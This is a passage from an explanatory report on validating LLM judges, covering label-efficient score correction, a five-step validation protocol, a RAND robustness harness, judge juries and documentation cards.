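The correction barely improved the ranking, partly because four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system, which is easy to identify as the worst. It greatly improved the scores themselves, which matters when a team releases a product only if its quality exceeds a fixed threshold. The last two rows leave out the unhelpful system, for which the method failed.

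Using all the prompts and labels for 5% of the baseline's answers, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order for $4.05, versus $55 to have GPT-5 label everything. These prices imply about 250 labels instead of 25,000. They exclude the check in step 3, which would add 200–800 labels for the four other systems. The check costs little with GPT-5 labels, but with human labels it could cost more than fitting the curve.

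The method failed or became unreliable in several situations:

- **A very different system.** The check in step 3 detected the large overestimate for the unhelpful system, but it could miss smaller errors. If labels typically differ from predictions by 0.2, a check with 100 labels has a margin of error of about 0.04, which may exceed the difference between two versions of a product.
- **Errors that cancel out.** The check looks only at the average. If the curve overrates answers about billing and underrates answers about delivery by the same amount, the system can pass.
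- **An unrepresentative sample.** In a separate test on pairs of responses, the first response won about half the time. When it won only 30% or as many as 70% of the labelled pairs, the estimate was off by 0.14. The Rogan–Gladen correction was almost unaffected, though it was less precise when the proportions matched. A team that uses targeted sampling therefore has to weight its labels here too.
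- **No new responses.** Landesberg and Narayan also tried to estimate each system's quality by reweighting the baseline's old responses. This put only 47% of pairs in the right order, no better than guessing.

### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Some tests need no labels from the team's own traffic. Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before deploying a judge, which they call the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol:

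1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of responses in both orders and measure how far the share of wins for the first position is from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same cases at temperature 0, with caching off so that it produces a new verdict each time.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with labels based on preference and one with labels based on correctness.
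5. If its repeated verdicts agree at a level above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The protocol would have detected the judges that repeated the same position-biased verdicts. Testing 500 pairs in both orders three times takes only 3,000 judge calls. A team can learn more by running the second and third steps on its own responses than by running them only on a public benchmark.

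The limit of 0.10 is generous. If a judge never declares a tie, a position bias of 0.10 means position could be deciding one pair in five. The measure can also hide inconsistency. A judge that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the order is swapped would have a position bias of zero if it favoured the first response in half of those pairs and the second in the other half. Reporting how often the verdict changes would reveal the inconsistency.

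A judge can pass all five steps and still miss the faults in a particular product, because the faults in both benchmarks may differ from the product's. A team should run the steps with its own prompt and settings. The checks for position bias don't apply to a monitor that judges one answer at a time.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that tests how a judge responds to altered text. A language model creates most of the alterations, and people can accept, edit or reject each one. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting a safe response so that it breaks the rules, while others should not, such as paraphrasing, adding blank lines or lengthening a response without changing its content. The tool can also give the judge the same text more than once, generate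 examples for each level of a scoring scale, and insert or remove violations in records of an agent's actions.

The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays scored from 1 to 6 and on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the four judges gave the expected verdict on average:

| Change to the text | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
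|---|---|---|---|
| None, same text repeated | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines | 35% | 62% | 73% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 53% | 55% | 83% |
| Indentation | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | – | 63% | 50% |

No judge was reliable on every test. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes affect judges more than wording changes do. The evidence is mixed, because the tool appears to compare each verdict with the expected label rather than with the judge's verdict on the original text. On the essays, judges did about as badly on repeated, unaltered text as on text with new blank lines or indentation, so they may have disagreed with the labels from the start. Layout changes do seem to have lowered accuracy on HarmBench, but paraphrasing lowered it more on FORTRESS.

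Each benchmark also has only around ten source texts. If a judge gets half of ten cases right, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points.

A fourth test used 16 altered agent records with violations and 16 without. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, missed 5 of the 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and raised 4 false alarms. The sample is too small to rank the judges, but a team could run the same test on more records to learn which kind of error to expect. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records to make the violations realistic.

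Based on the paper's figures, running the tests costs no more than about $2 per judge for each of the three benchmarks in the table, excluding human review time. A team that uses the tool on its own data should also record the judge's verdict on each original text, so that it can distinguish the judge's sensitivity to layout from ordinary disagreement with the label.

### Does combining judges help?

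If no single judge is good enough, a team can combine several. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, tested a method called Jury-on-Demand with a pool of ten models. For each model, the researchers trained a small program to predict when its score would be close to a human one, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. For each new answer, the method picks the judges predicted to be most reliable and averages their scores, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reliability.

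The table shows Kendall's correlation with human scores on one task, judging whether answers stick to the documents supplied:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 |
| Fixed jury, weights fitted to human labels | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

The plain average did worse than the best single judge, so adding judges without checking them against human labels can worsen results. Fitted weights brought a small gain, and choosing judges for each answer brought another. The gain also varied by dataset. For judging completeness, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.54 on one dataset, compared with 0.42 for the best single judge, but only 0.44 compared with 0.43 on another.

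A jury still needs human labels, because the method uses them to learn when to trust each judge. Li and colleagues drew their training and test cases from the same datasets, and what the method learned carried over only partly to subjects it hadn't trained on. It was also less accurate on long answers, where all the judges tended to do poorly. Each verdict requires several judge calls, three in the best setup for this task. A team that already has labels could first use them to find the best single judge, then check whether a fixed jury improves on it enough to justify the extra calls.

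### What to record

Test results are hard to interpret later if nobody knows which judge produced them. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a set of 45 questions for documenting an LLM judge, grouped into five cards:

| Card | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Context | The task, the cases, the audience and the known risks |
| Evaluation criteria | What the judge should measure, how the team chose the criteria and what they miss |
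| Prototyping | The test cases, including difficult ones, the models and prompts tried, and when the team stopped making changes |
| Pipeline | The model version and access date, settings, full prompt, cost and method of calculating the final score |
| Evaluation | The results by subgroup, their limits, the harm a wrong verdict could cause and the plan for testing again |

Recording the judge's model version, access date and prompt helps a team work out whether a change in scores comes from the product or from the judge. A record of how many prompts the team tried is also useful, because if it tests 20 prompts on the same 200 cases and keeps the best, luck probably accounts for part of that prompt's score.

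Chehbouni and colleagues base the cards on earlier research into measurement and documentation, but they don't test whether using the cards leads to better judges. Answering all 45 questions for a minor internal tool may not be worth the time. Teams that use targeted sampling should also record each case's chance of selection, because they need it to recalculate the weights.

A team should retest its judge on a regular schedule and also when certain changes occur. If the judge's model or prompt changes, the team needs to re-score its existing labelled cases, but if the product gains a new feature or group of users, it needs new labels. If the team uses the judge to decide which changes to release, it can also run occasional A/B tests.
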